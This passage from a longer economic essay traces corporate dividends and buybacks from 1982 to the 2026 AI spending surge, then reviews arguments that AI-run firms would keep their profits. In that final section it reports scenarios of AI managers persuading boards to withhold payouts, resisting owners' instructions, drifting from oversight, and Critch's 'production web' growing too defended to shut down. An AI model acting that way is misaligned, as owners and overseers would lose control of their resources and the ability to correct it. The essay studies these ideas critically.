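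Only about $1.6 trillion of the new shares were sold for cash. Companies gave another $2.3 trillion of shares to employees and used about $0.9 trillion of shares to buy other businesses. Fried and Wang subtract both amounts too. If a company gives an employee a $100 share and the employee sells it to an investor, the effect is the same as if the company had sold the share to the investor and paid the employee $100 in cash.

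That is the right way to measure what shareholders earn from owning shares. But the employee is a person too, so the investor's $100 has only moved from one person to another. If we subtract only the shares that companies sold for cash, public companies sent people about $6.4 trillion, or roughly 80% of their profits. Much of the difference between 80% and 41% was pay for work, which people would no longer receive if companies had no employees.

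After 2016, companies outside finance continued to retire more shares than they issued. The difference was $611 billion in 2023, $398 billion in 2024 and $304 billion in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*. Shareholders also received dividends. Share issues then overtook buybacks in the first quarter of 2026, and SpaceX's offering in June widened the gap, according to Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026).

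Shareholders may put a dividend straight into a private company, and the figures for public companies don't count that investment. Fried and Wang mention this as a benefit of payouts, since the money can fund new businesses. But money that moves between companies this way hasn't paid for anybody's consumption.

*Reconciling Macroeconomics and Finance for the U.S. Corporate Sector* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2025) uses national accounts from 1929 to 2023, which cover private companies as well. It measures the cash left for shareholders and lenders after companies have paid for wages, taxes and investment. This cash flow roughly doubled as a share of corporate output between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Towards the end of that period, the rise came mainly from a fall in workers' share of output, and companies did not invest all of the money they no longer paid in wages.

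The estimate of owners' cash flow is fairly robust. Accountants often treat the cost of developing a brand or training staff as an ordinary expense when it is an investment. Correcting this would raise profit and investment by the same amount, so the difference between them would not change. However, the figures exclude the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and include the American subsidiaries of foreign ones.

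Atkeson and colleagues also tried to separate the return on buildings and equipment from what they call factorless income, which is profit beyond the cost of labor and capital. Factorless income rose from about 2% of corporate output in 2000 to about 10%, while the return on buildings and equipment fell close to the level that would mean, by the 1989 test, that the country had too much of them. This split depends on their assumption that the relationship between capital, labor and output has stayed the same for a century, but it shows how owners could receive more cash even while an extra dollar of investment earned very little.

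### From the company to the household

Most people who own shares own them through a fund. American investment funds held about $28.0 trillion of shares at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *Non-MMF Investment Funds; Corporate Equities; Asset, Level*. A pension fund may receive a dividend thirty years before it pays the pension. If it uses the dividend to buy existing shares from a person, the seller can spend the money now, but if it buys newly issued shares, the money goes back to a company.

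Nonfinancial companies themselves owned about $3.6 trillion of shares at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Asset, Level*. A dividend on those shares goes to the company that owns them, and people receive it only if that company pays it out.

A country's companies can pay out much more than its households receive, because dividends to foreign shareholders leave the country. A country can also invest more than it saves by bringing in foreign money. These flows cancel out for the world as a whole, so the consumption identity holds there without adjusting for trade.

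Governments take part of a company's profit in tax before it can pay a dividend. They may also own shares, as Norway does through its sovereign wealth fund. The money from both can fund pensions, schools or cash payments, which also benefit people who own no shares. Governments can also reinvest it or spend it on things that households do not consume, such as weapons.

### An economy with almost no wages

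In Diamond's model, companies can take in more than they pay out only because workers keep buying new shares with their wages. If nobody earned wages, people's only income would come from capital, so they could not keep putting more into companies than they got out. Companies as a group could invest all of their income, but no more.

The worst case for human owners would therefore be one in which companies invested everything and people consumed nothing. Capital income would then equal investment, so the 1989 test would be inconclusive, even though people could clearly gain by consuming some of the output.

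An economy could pass the test for dynamic efficiency if companies reinvested slightly less than all their income. Suppose capital worth $400 produces $100 a year after wear and tear, there are no wages, and companies always reinvest 99% of their income. The economy grows by almost 25% a year. People consume $1 in the first year, or 0.25% of the value of the capital, and that share stays the same because consumption and capital grow at the same rate. The economy is dynamically efficient because people could consume more today only if somebody consumed less later. But people alive today might starve before consumption grew enough to support them.

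We also can't infer from the historical figures how much companies would invest if wages disappeared. In 1985 American investment was 16.5% of output and 59% of capital income. If wages disappeared, people could consume 83.5% of output if companies kept investing the same share of output, but only 41% if they kept investing the same share of capital income. Capital income stayed between 24% and 28.5% of output from 1946 to 1985, so that record provides little evidence of which ratio would hold if capital income rose to 100%. The recent rise in owners' cash flow is some evidence for the higher consumption figure, but wages have fallen by only a small part of output, and people have still been running the companies.

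The 1989 test also does not depend on who receives the payouts. In Abel and colleagues' model, young people use their wages to buy shares from old people. Without wages, the young would have to inherit shares or get money elsewhere, such as from the government. If one family owned every company and consumed a quarter of the world's output, the economy could pass the test by a wide margin even if everyone else received nothing.

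## Buybacks and companies that paid nothing for decades, 1967–2026

American companies as a group send their owners a large part of their profits, but since the early 1980s they have shifted from dividends towards buybacks. Gustavo Grullon and Roni Michaely found in *Dividends, Share Repurchases, and the Substitution Hypothesis* (2002) that companies spent 13 cents on buybacks for every dollar of dividends in 1980, and $1.13 in 2000. By then most listed companies paid no dividend, and a few that had paid none for decades later became some of the most valuable in the world.

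### The 1982 rule

A company that buys its own shares adds to the demand for them and may push up the price. Before 1982 American companies could legally do this, but a large buyback exposed them to a charge of manipulating the market. In November 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 10b-18, which protects a company from that charge if it keeps within four limits on each day it buys:

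- It uses only one broker.
- It stays out of the first trade of the day and the last minutes of trading.
- It pays no more than the highest independent bid or the last price, whichever is higher.
- It buys no more than a quarter of the shares that normally change hands in a day.

If investors trade a million of a company's shares a day at $50, the rule protects the company when it buys up to $12.5 million worth a day, or about $3 billion a year. The rule doesn't protect a company that buys while hiding important news.

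Buybacks had a large tax advantage over dividends. In 1982 a top-rate taxpayer who received a $100 dividend owed $50. One who had bought a share for $60 and sold it to the company for $100 owed 20% of the $40 gain, or $8. Companies could also stop a buyback without alarming investors the way a dividend cut does. Executives with stock options preferred buybacks because a dividend lowers the share price and option holders don't receive it.

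Taxes had favored buybacks before 1982 too, so they can't explain why buybacks took off when they did. The new rule is a better explanation, but raiders were also starting to threaten companies that held too much cash, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Fewer companies that pay dividends

*Disappearing Dividends* (2001), by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, found that 66.5% of listed American companies, excluding financial companies and utilities, paid a dividend in 1978, but only 20.8% did in 1999.

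Part of the fall came from the many small, fast-growing and unprofitable companies that joined the stock market after 1978, since companies like that had rarely paid dividends. To see whether this explained the whole fall, Fama and French used data from 1963 to 1977 to estimate how likely a company was to pay, given its size, profits and growth, and then applied the estimate to later companies. Fewer of them paid than the estimate predicted, so companies of the same kind had become less inclined to pay.

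DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner found in *Are Dividends Disappearing?* (2004) that the total dividends industrial companies paid to shareholders rose by more than inflation between 1978 and 2000, even though the number of companies paying them fell by more than half. Most of the companies that dropped out had paid very little, and increases by a small number of very large companies more than made up for the loss.

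The fraction of companies that paid dividends began to recover after 2000. Many companies that had listed in the 1990s were maturing, and after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, investors wanted proof that profits were real. In 2003 Congress also cut the top tax rate on dividends from 38.6% to 15%.

The life-cycle theory of dividends explains much of this pattern. A young company has more good projects than money, so it keeps all its profits and raises more money from investors. As it matures, its profits grow and its best projects run out, so it starts to pay dividends. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz tested the theory in the paper where they imagined the largest dividend payers hoarding $1.8 trillion. They found that companies usually paid dividends if most of their equity came from past profits, and almost never did if they had raised most of it from shareholders.

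Payouts make sense once a company matures, but somebody still has to decide to make them. The oil companies Jensen described kept drilling after they had run out of good projects.

### Berkshire Hathaway's one dividend

Several large companies have gone a long time without paying a dividend, but most bought back shares for at least part of that time.

| Company | Period without a dividend | Buybacks during it |
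|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | Since 1967 | Mainly from 2011 |
| Microsoft | From its 1986 listing to 2003 | Regular from about 1990 |
| Apple | 1996 to 2012 | Almost none |
| Amazon | Since its 1997 listing | Occasional |
| Alphabet (Google) | From its 2004 listing to 2024 | Regular from 2015 |
| Meta (Facebook) | From its 2012 listing to 2024 | Regular from 2017 |

Warren Buffett took control of Berkshire Hathaway, a struggling textile company, in 1965. In January 1967 the company paid a dividend of 10 cents a share, about $100,000 in total. Buffett used the company's profits to buy insurers, a railroad, utilities and shares in other companies.

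In 1983 he published a test for whether a company should keep its profits. Each dollar retained should, over time, add at least a dollar to the company's market value. A dollar invested at less than the cost of capital should fail. The test's weakness is that market value depends on what investors expect to receive later. A company that would never pay its shareholders could pass for as long as investors believed it would, and almost any company can pass in a rising market.

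Buffett's results are hard to attribute to a rising market. From 1965 to 2024, Berkshire's shares gained an average of 19.9% a year, compared with 10.4% for the S&P 500 including dividends. When a shareholder proposed a dividend in 2014, holders of the cheaper Class B shares voted against it by about 47 to 1. The vote is unusually direct evidence that a company's owners preferred it to keep the money, though it doesn't show what shareholders in general want, because investors who wanted dividends had mostly bought something else.

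Buffett told shareholders who needed cash to sell a few shares each year. In his 2012 letter, he imagined two people who each own half of a company with $2 million of net assets. The company earns 12% a year on those assets, and its shares sell for 25% more than the value of its net assets. If it pays out a third of its profit, each owner gets $40,000 in the first year and has shares worth $2.70 million after ten years. If it pays nothing and each owner sells 3.2% of their shares every year, each still gets $40,000 in the first year but has shares worth $2.80 million after ten years.

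The advantage comes from the 25% premium. If the shares sold at a price equal to the net assets, the two policies would leave the owners about equally well off. The two owners would also need outsiders to buy their shares, and by the tenth year their combined stake would have fallen from 100% to 72%.

Berkshire has paid some cash to investors in other ways. It spent about $78 billion on buybacks from 2018 to 2024, and in 2016 it paid about $32 billion in cash to the shareholders of Precision Castparts, a maker of aircraft parts. But Buffett would only buy back shares for less than he thought they were worth, and he stopped in 2024 as the price rose. By September 2025 the company had about $382 billion in cash and Treasury bills. Greg Abel replaced Buffett as chief executive at the start of 2026. The 1967 dividend was the only one Berkshire paid under Buffett. Shareholders had trusted Buffett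 with their money because of his record, which Abel does not have.

### Microsoft and Apple

Microsoft paid no dividend for its first seventeen years as a public company, but it bought back billions of dollars of shares, largely to offset the shares it gave employees. Many of those employees became rich by selling their shares to the public. Microsoft announced its first dividend in January 2003, when it had more than $40 billion in cash. By the middle of 2004 it had about $60 billion.

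That July Microsoft announced a plan to return up to $75 billion over four years, including a special dividend of $3 a share. By then its growth had slowed, it had settled several of the largest antitrust claims against it, and the 2003 tax cut had made dividends more attractive. Microsoft paid the special dividend, about $32 billion in total, in December 2004. Personal income in the United States rose by 3.7% that month, and would have risen by well under 1% without the dividend.

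Apple stopped paying dividends in 1996, when it was losing money. It recovered under Steve Jobs, who preferred to keep the cash, and had about $98 billion by the end of 2011. In March 2012, five months after Jobs died, his successor, Tim Cook, announced a regular dividend and a $10 billion buyback. The investors David Einhorn and Carl Icahn pressed for more. In 2013 Apple raised its planned payouts to $100 billion by the end of 2015. It borrowed $17 billion to help pay for them because bringing home its foreign profits would have meant a large tax bill.

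By 2015 Apple and General Electric were buying back more stock than any other American company (Gandel, 2015). In its 2024 financial year Apple spent $95 billion on buybacks and $15 billion on dividends. It had gone from paying shareholders nothing to being one of the largest payers in history, after a change of chief executive and some pressure from shareholders, who could have voted against the board.

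### Meta, Alphabet and Amazon

Meta's shareholders had no such vote. In 2022 the company was spending heavily on virtual reality, and its share price fell by 64%. The investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking it to cut staff and capital spending. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled a majority of the votes, could have ignored him, but within weeks Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, and it later cut its investment plans. In February 2024 it announced its first dividend, of 50 cents a share, and another $50 billion of buybacks. The shares rose by 20% the next day. Meta had reported excellent profits at the same time, so the dividend doesn't account for the whole rise.

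Alphabet followed in April 2024 with a dividend of 20 cents a share and $70 billion of buybacks. Both companies had already returned money through buybacks for years, so the first dividends were a smaller change than they appeared.

Amazon has never paid a dividend. For much of its history it had little profit, because it spent heavily on low prices, warehouses and new businesses. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders that the company would put long-term cash flow ahead of reported profit. Shareholders have had to sell shares to get cash, and Bezos sold more than $13 billion worth in 2024. The company has not bought back any shares since 2022, according to 李 (2026), *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*.

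### Shares with extra votes

Zuckerberg controls Meta with about 13% of its shares, because most of them carry ten votes each while the public's carry one. If a founder holds a fraction f of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one, then

**founder's fraction of the votes = 10f / (1 + 9f)**

The founder has a majority of the votes when f is more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%, and has 60% of them when f is 13%. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes through the same arrangement. Alphabet can also issue shares with no votes to raise money or pay staff without weakening the founders' control.

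Such a founder loses only 13 cents of every dollar the company wastes, and the outside shareholders who lose the rest can't vote the founder out.

The evidence on what such founders do with the money is mixed. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Masulis, Wang and Xie found that as insiders' votes grew relative to their shares, outsiders valued the company's cash less, and its acquisitions were more likely to lose money for shareholders. The cash finding relies on the kind of estimate that Halford and colleagues showed to be unreliable, but the acquisitions finding does not. In *Corporate Payout Policy in Dual-Class Firms* (2014), Jordan, Liu and Wu found that dual-class companies paid more in dividends than similar companies with one vote per share. Their explanation was that investors who cannot vote the founder out want a steady dividend as reassurance.

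At any time in recent years, Amazon's shareholders could have elected directors who favored a dividend, because each share has one vote and Bezos owns less than a tenth of the shares.

### The fall in payouts in 2026

In 2026 the large technology companies spent so much on data centers for AI that most of them stopped buying back shares. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the expected capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta for the year at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. On October 30 Reuters published an analysis of company reports and market data covering these four and Oracle, according to 东方财富网's *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, gives these totals for the first nine months of the year:

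| Five companies, January–September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | about $422 billion | $542.9 billion |
| Capital spending | about $279 billion | $556.9 billion |
| Free cash flow (accounting sense) | $143.5 billion | −$14.0 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37.0 billion |
| Buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Payout as a share of cash from operations | 27.4% | 9.3% |

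(The first two figures for 2025 follow from the others.)

In 2025 the companies could pay for all their dividends and buybacks out of free cash flow. In 2026 they had to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares to raise about $65 billion to cover both the deficit and the payout. They protected their dividends and cut buybacks, as executives surveyed by Brav and colleagues had said they would.

Alphabet and Meta, which had bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025, bought none in 2026, according to 李. Buybacks had reduced the number of Alphabet shares by 9.5% from the end of 2020 to the end of 2025, so the stake of a shareholder who never sold grew by about a tenth. In 2026 Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and another $29 billion by borrowing. Microsoft still covered its capital spending from operations, but it cut its quarterly buybacks from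 $5.7 billion to $4.4 billion and sold $25 billion of bonds.

The retreat has not spread to companies in general. Worldwide buybacks rose by 26.8% to $572 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with technology companies the largest source, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026). In the United States, financial and energy companies bought back more (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Some of the five companies' data center spending also reached shareholders indirectly, as revenue for chipmakers such as Nvidia, which had already spent about $34 billion on buybacks in its 2025 financial year.

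Alphabet and Meta are hard to reconcile with the life-cycle theory. Both began to pay dividends in 2024, as mature companies should, but two years later they were investing like young ones. This is consistent with the theory if AI gave them a new supply of good projects. But in that case a company's age is no guide to when it will pay, and shareholders who expect a payout once growth slows may find that managers spend the money on new projects instead.

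### Dividends at the AI developers

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together the two offerings brought in about three times what the five large technology companies paid their shareholders in nine months. (Existing holders also sold shares in Anthropic's offering, so part of its total may have gone to them.)

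Anthropic states in its prospectus that it will not pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026), which relies on a social media post by the prediction market Kalshi. SpaceX had told its investors much the same. A company that pays no dividends can also keep its earnings in the bank, so the policy alone doesn't support 24/7 Wall St.'s conclusion that every dollar Anthropic earns goes back into computing and models. When it filed, Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised from investors, but it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count, so it has an obvious use for the cash.

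Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Henry Ford lost in court after testifying that he ran his company for everybody's good, but Anthropic's directors could give a similar reason for withholding a dividend because their legal duty includes considering more than shareholders' interests.

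People have already made money from Anthropic without a dividend. Its staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The buyers supplied the cash for those sales, and they now need either a payout or another buyer to get cash from their shares.

Shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic may have to wait a long time for payouts. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated how much revenue the two companies would need to justify the valuations at which investors had bought shares earlier that year, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. If investors want a return of 15% a year and each company eventually turns 25% of its revenue into free cash flow, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in its tenth year and Anthropic $1.47 trillion.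 If investors want only 10% and the companies turn 40% of revenue into free cash flow, those requirements fall to $347 billion and $386 billion.

In the first case, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it will generate after the tenth year. Peterson follows the usual method and counts that cash when the company generates it. An investor could therefore be right about the growth of AI for a decade and still lose most of their investment if the company then refused to pay out the cash.

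### Investment or empire building

By Jensen's test, the five companies are wasting money if their data centers earn less than the cost of capital. Nobody outside the companies can know that yet, and their negative free cash flow doesn't show it.

The question will be hard to answer even in a few years. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the $556.9 billion buys equipment that lasts six years. To earn 10% a year, the equipment would have to bring in about $128 billion a year more than the companies would have received without it. To earn 5%, it would need about $110 billion. The difference of $18 billion a year is about 2.5% of the five companies' current yearly cash from operations, and an outsider could easily miss it among the other things that affect their business.

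There are signs of real demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted revenue not yet booked. Investors also supplied new money willingly. When Alphabet sold shares, it had to persuade buyers that its plans were worth funding, and Easterbrook thought this kind of scrutiny kept managers honest. In October 2025 investors were increasingly favoring companies that invested in AI over those that offered dividends and buybacks, according to Reuters' *Buybacks take backseat as AI drives record US capex spending* (2025).

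Investors were less sure about large AI spending in 2026. Apple had avoided it by using other companies' models, and its shares had risen by 23% by late July (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% in a week at the end of October. But Alphabet had also missed profit forecasts after losing $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies, so the fall is weaker evidence that investors disliked the spending than the drop in oil companies' shares when they announced more exploration.

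Investors may also be slow to notice wasteful spending because earnings per share reflect the cost of a data center only gradually. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan said investors cared "so much more" about earnings per share than about free cash flow. Fridson (2026), in *AI could end Wall Street’s EPS obsession*, argued that they were already starting to focus more on cash.

Founder control does not explain the spending very well, because Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder and have spent on a similar scale to Alphabet and Meta. The companies may instead all be spending because each fears losing customers to the others. Each company's plan could then make sense on its own even though the group builds too much. A person who owns all five through an index fund would pay for the excess, even if no manager had expanded a company for personal benefit.

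The difference in control will matter more if the companies run out of good projects. Shareholders of Microsoft and Amazon could then vote out directors who refused to return the cash, while at Alphabet and Meta the founders would decide whether to return it.

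## The argument that AI-run firms would keep their profits, 1986–2026

The founders of Meta and Alphabet can refuse to pay dividends, but they would receive a large part of any dividend they approved. Since 1986 several writers have imagined companies run by machines that would gain nothing from a payout. They worry that such companies would serve only themselves, but they give different reasons and often mix them. The AI managers might value growth for its own sake, competition might favor companies that pay out nothing, or the owners might lose the power to demand their money.

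### A company that buys itself

The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined an early example in *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986). The company buys back all its own shares, so that nobody owns it, and machines take over the work and the management. Dan-Cohen used this "personless corporation" to think about what the law protects when it gives rights to an organization, not to make a forecast.

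Such a company has already paid its former owners by buying back their shares. People lose the profit it makes afterwards, which goes to no one.

A company would find it hard to buy back all its own shares at fair prices. Suppose its business is worth $900 and it has bought back every share but one. The last share is worth $900. If the company saves $900 to buy it, the share is then worth $1,800, because its holder also owns the cash. However long the company saves, it will be $900 short. It can borrow the difference, but then its lenders have a claim on its profits. Otherwise the last shareholder has to sell the share for less than it is worth or give it away, which a founder might do on purpose.

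### Humans as the last stockholders

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy made up entirely of AI-run companies. He began with one that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program, and each change raises its profits. Then an algorithm-run investment fund buys the company, and its batteries come to power trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would build mines, roads and factories and grow very fast, but for no purpose.

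He also gave a smaller example, in which one company makes mining robots from steel and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, both could expand forever without any human customers.

Alexander then argued against his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people. A loop that served nobody could form by accident, but no one would have a reason to pay for it. People also had to invest in the first companies. Even if those companies own others, which own others in turn, people should still be at the end of the chain as the "stockholders of last resort". He was unsure of this and added "(is this right?)".

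He was right about who is entitled to the money, but those people may not control whether it is paid. Imagine ten companies that each own 10% of each of the other nine, while people own the remaining 10% of each. If one company pays a $100 dividend, people get $10 and the other companies get $90. If those companies pass on everything they receive, people get another $9, then $8.10, and so on until they have the full $100. People therefore have a claim on all the profits, but the companies' managers cast 90% of the votes at every shareholders' meeting. If the managers agree to pass nothing on, people can't outvote them.

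Alexander also imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematics. He thought the charity would do little to turn the economy away from people because its influence would only match its share of the money, perhaps 0.1%, though this reasoning depends on the share staying small.

### Pueyo's equation

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gave a reason why it might not stay small. He wrote the retained earnings of all companies together as

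**RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g**

Companies produce F from natural resources R, labor L and capital K. From this they pay wages at the rate w. For each unit of capital, they also pay households i in dividends and interest and lose δ to wear and tear. They pay g in taxes, minus anything governments give them. Dividends between companies cancel out, so they are left out.

In an invented example, companies produce $100, pay $55 in wages, $15 to households that own capital and $10 in taxes, and lose $12 to wear and tear, which leaves $8 to retain. If machines do all the work and wages fall to zero, companies can retain $63. If they also stop paying households for their capital, they can retain $78.

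Like Galbraith, Pueyo thought that companies grow mainly by retaining profit. He therefore expected companies that retain more to spread by a kind of natural selection, whether or not anyone intends it. Companies that pay households would lose out to those that belong to other companies or have no real owners, such as nonprofits. People would have no wages or dividends, so companies would produce only for one another's investment. Pueyo called the role of humans who lived off such companies "parasitic". Parasites in nature usually die young and survive as a species by breeding fast, and he could think of no equivalent for shareholders.

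The comparison of shareholders to parasites omits their legal power to vote to replace a company's directors. Pueyo deliberately assumed a world in which governments barely interfere with markets and technology has almost reached its limits. He wrote the thought experiment to support degrowth, a movement that opposes pursuing economic growth for its own sake, and did not estimate how likely it was.

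Nonprofits are also a test of his claim. They have no owners to pay, yet they have not taken over most industries. They run many American hospitals and universities but have little presence in steel or software. One likely reason is that they cannot sell shares, so they have to grow on profits, loans and donations. But nonprofits are run by people, who may work less hard without owners to answer to, and AI managers might not have that weakness.

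### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described the most detailed scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021. Companies adopt software that advises managers and soon replaces them, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other in materials, construction and robots, until this "production web" needs nothing from anyone else. Most of the automated companies' workers leave with generous retirement packages, and people enjoy plentiful cheap goods.

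Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Critics can't easily win in court, because low prices make it hard to show that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals differ from their own, the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

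Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks automating themselves instead of losing their customers. The outcome was the same each time. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. He concluded that fixing one company or one AI system might not be enough, because competitive pressure would lead the others to the same outcome.

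One reader objected that Critch assumed companies would always adopt the most efficient method, although large ones can stay inefficient for a long time. A more basic gap is that Critch never explains when shareholders stop receiving money or what happens when they ask for it, even though the companies in the story still have boards and presumably owners.

The reasons that these writers give for permanent retention depend on different facts:

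| Why companies would keep their profits | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| AI managers value growth | AI systems decide on payouts, prefer size or output to paying owners, and resist or evade instructions to pay |
| Competition favors retention | Companies grow mainly from their own profits, keep the same payout policy for decades, and harm slower rivals as well as outgrowing them |
| Owners lose power | Shareholders' votes no longer decide who runs the company, or courts and governments no longer enforce the result |

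If shareholders can replace an AI manager that retains too much profit, they lose only what it wastes before they act. They can also still vote for a payout when competition makes one costly. Wasteful retention and competitive pressure would both do far more damage if owners had also lost the power to demand payment.

### Why a company would act against its shareholders

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, asked about this gap in a comment under Critch's post. Critch had loosely described each company's goal as maximizing production. Christiano asked why a company would have that goal if it was aligned with its shareholders, so that its AI systems tried to do what the shareholders wanted. He argued that an aligned company would automate just as fast as the others, trade with them and invest just as efficiently. He accepted that competition would make companies invest heavily, but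 he could not infer from this what would happen to the eventual proceeds. He also could not see how a company would lose so much control of its resources that it could no longer give them to its shareholders.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first, he suggested, the board would meet regularly with its AI chief executive to check that it was still doing what they wanted. Because the meetings would slow the company down, the board would tell the AI to act more on its own, even though it might warn them that its decisions would drift away from their wishes. Every board would prefer that all boards kept holding the meetings, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. Critch saw this as a failure of companies to agree with one another, which better alignment alone would not prevent.

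Christiano thought an AI was plainly misaligned if it took its owners' property and didn't return it when they asked.

Christiano's argument is especially strong for payouts. A board that skips its meetings may miss thousands of decisions it would have disliked, but a dividend takes one instruction, and shareholders notice at once if the money doesn't arrive. So a board could stop supervising everything else and still insist on a payment every quarter.

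The AI running a firm might persuade the board not to pay out profits. Henry Ford kept profits in his company to build more factories, and a very capable AI system could always propose another project, with arguments the directors could not answer. They would have no easy way to tell whether it was right. An honest AI adviser might help them, but they would first have to know that it was honest.

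An AI manager could also keep the money because its owners gave it the wrong goal. Another commenter pointed out that companies usually aim for a high share price, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. In the ten-owner example, a $100 dividend cut the value of the company from $1,000 to $900. An AI system told to maximize the company's total market value could therefore treat every dividend as a loss. The owners could fix this by telling it to count payouts too, as long as it still took instructions.

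### Two companies that grow at different speeds

The argument from competition applies even if AI managers don't have strange goals. Suppose two companies each start with $100 of capital and earn 20% on it every year. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other pays its owners 5% of its capital each year and reinvests the rest of its earnings, so it grows at 15%.

| After | Capital of the company that pays nothing | Capital of the company that pays | Its next yearly payout | Its share of their combined capital |
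|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | $100 | $100 | $5 | 50% |
| 10 years | $619 | $405 | $20 | 40% |
| 25 years | $9,540 | $3,292 | $165 | 26% |
| 50 years | $910,000 | $108,400 | $5,420 | 11% |

After 50 years, the company that pays nothing is about 8.4 times larger than the other, so it leads in market share. But its owners have received nothing, while the smaller company now pays its owners about 54 times its initial capital every year.

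At these rates, Alexander's charity for mathematics would take about 160 years to grow from 0.1% of the economy to half of it, if it reinvested everything and everyone else paid out 5%. So the selection argument is right that firms that reinvest everything gain share over time, but how quickly they gain it depends mostly on how large the payout is compared with growth.

If both companies earned 100% a year and one still paid out 5% of its capital, the other would be only 1.4 times as large by the time it had grown 9,100-fold. The payout slows the company's growth less because it is a smaller fraction of profit. If the owners of the slower company in the table took a fixed $5 a year instead of 5% of its capital, it would never fall below three quarters of its rival's size. A fixed sum might fairly describe what people need to live on, since they don't eat twice as much when the economy doubles.

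Christiano made the same kind of argument to Critch. He estimated that if people in general save 99% of their income and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. This estimate was generous to Critch, because if wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share is multiplied by 10,000^(95/99 − 1), or about 0.69, a fall of less than a third.

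These calculations assume that a large company keeps earning 20% and does not harm the smaller one. If it runs out of good projects as it grows, it loses its lead. If it used its size to undercut the smaller company's prices until that company earned only 4%, the smaller company could no longer pay out 5% without shrinking. Owners would then lose money to selection, as Pueyo feared.

### When a smaller share makes people poorer

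Owners can get richer while their share of the economy shrinks, as long as the things they want to buy don't become too expensive. Computers and robots should get cheaper as companies build more of them, but land won't, and energy might not.

Suppose the price of land rises in step with the combined capital of the two companies. After 50 years, land costs about 5,100 times as much as at the start. The slower company's payout has risen about 1,080-fold, so it buys only a fifth as much land as before. If food needs a fixed amount of land, the owners could go hungry even with an income of thousands of dollars for every $100 they first invested.

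Pueyo raised this problem against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that even a tiny fraction of an astronomically large economy would make everybody rich. Pueyo replied that if most of the growth is in online services while food stays scarce, a tiny fraction of total income might buy only a tiny fraction of the food. He mentioned the role of biofuel demand in famines.

How soon this would matter depends on how scarce natural resources become. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) estimate that payments for natural resources make up at most about 5% of the world's income today and show few signs of rising. They expect the figure to approach 100% if companies eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but think it could stay low for a long time. While it stays low, a shrinking share of wealth would do people little harm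 as consumers.

Even when resources become scarce, somebody will own them. People who own farmland would gain from the higher prices, while people who own only shares would lose. Human owners could protect themselves by keeping enough land and energy to meet their own needs, as long as others respected their property.

A smaller share might also leave people unable to defend that property. Christiano thought competition was most likely to cause harm through a race to claim space or a war between groups that save more and groups that save less. Critch imagined a country gradually coming to be dominated by people who care mainly about productivity. The country outgrows its neighbor and begins to threaten it, so the neighbor adopts the same approach. He put the chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

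The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the leading powers, which by his figures produce about two fifths of the world's output, are willing to invade small countries for much less serious reasons than imminent extinction. He thought they would stop the threat if their AI advisers honestly warned them of it. His reply depends on those advisers being well aligned, as do many other arguments in this dispute.

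### How owners could lose the power to demand payment

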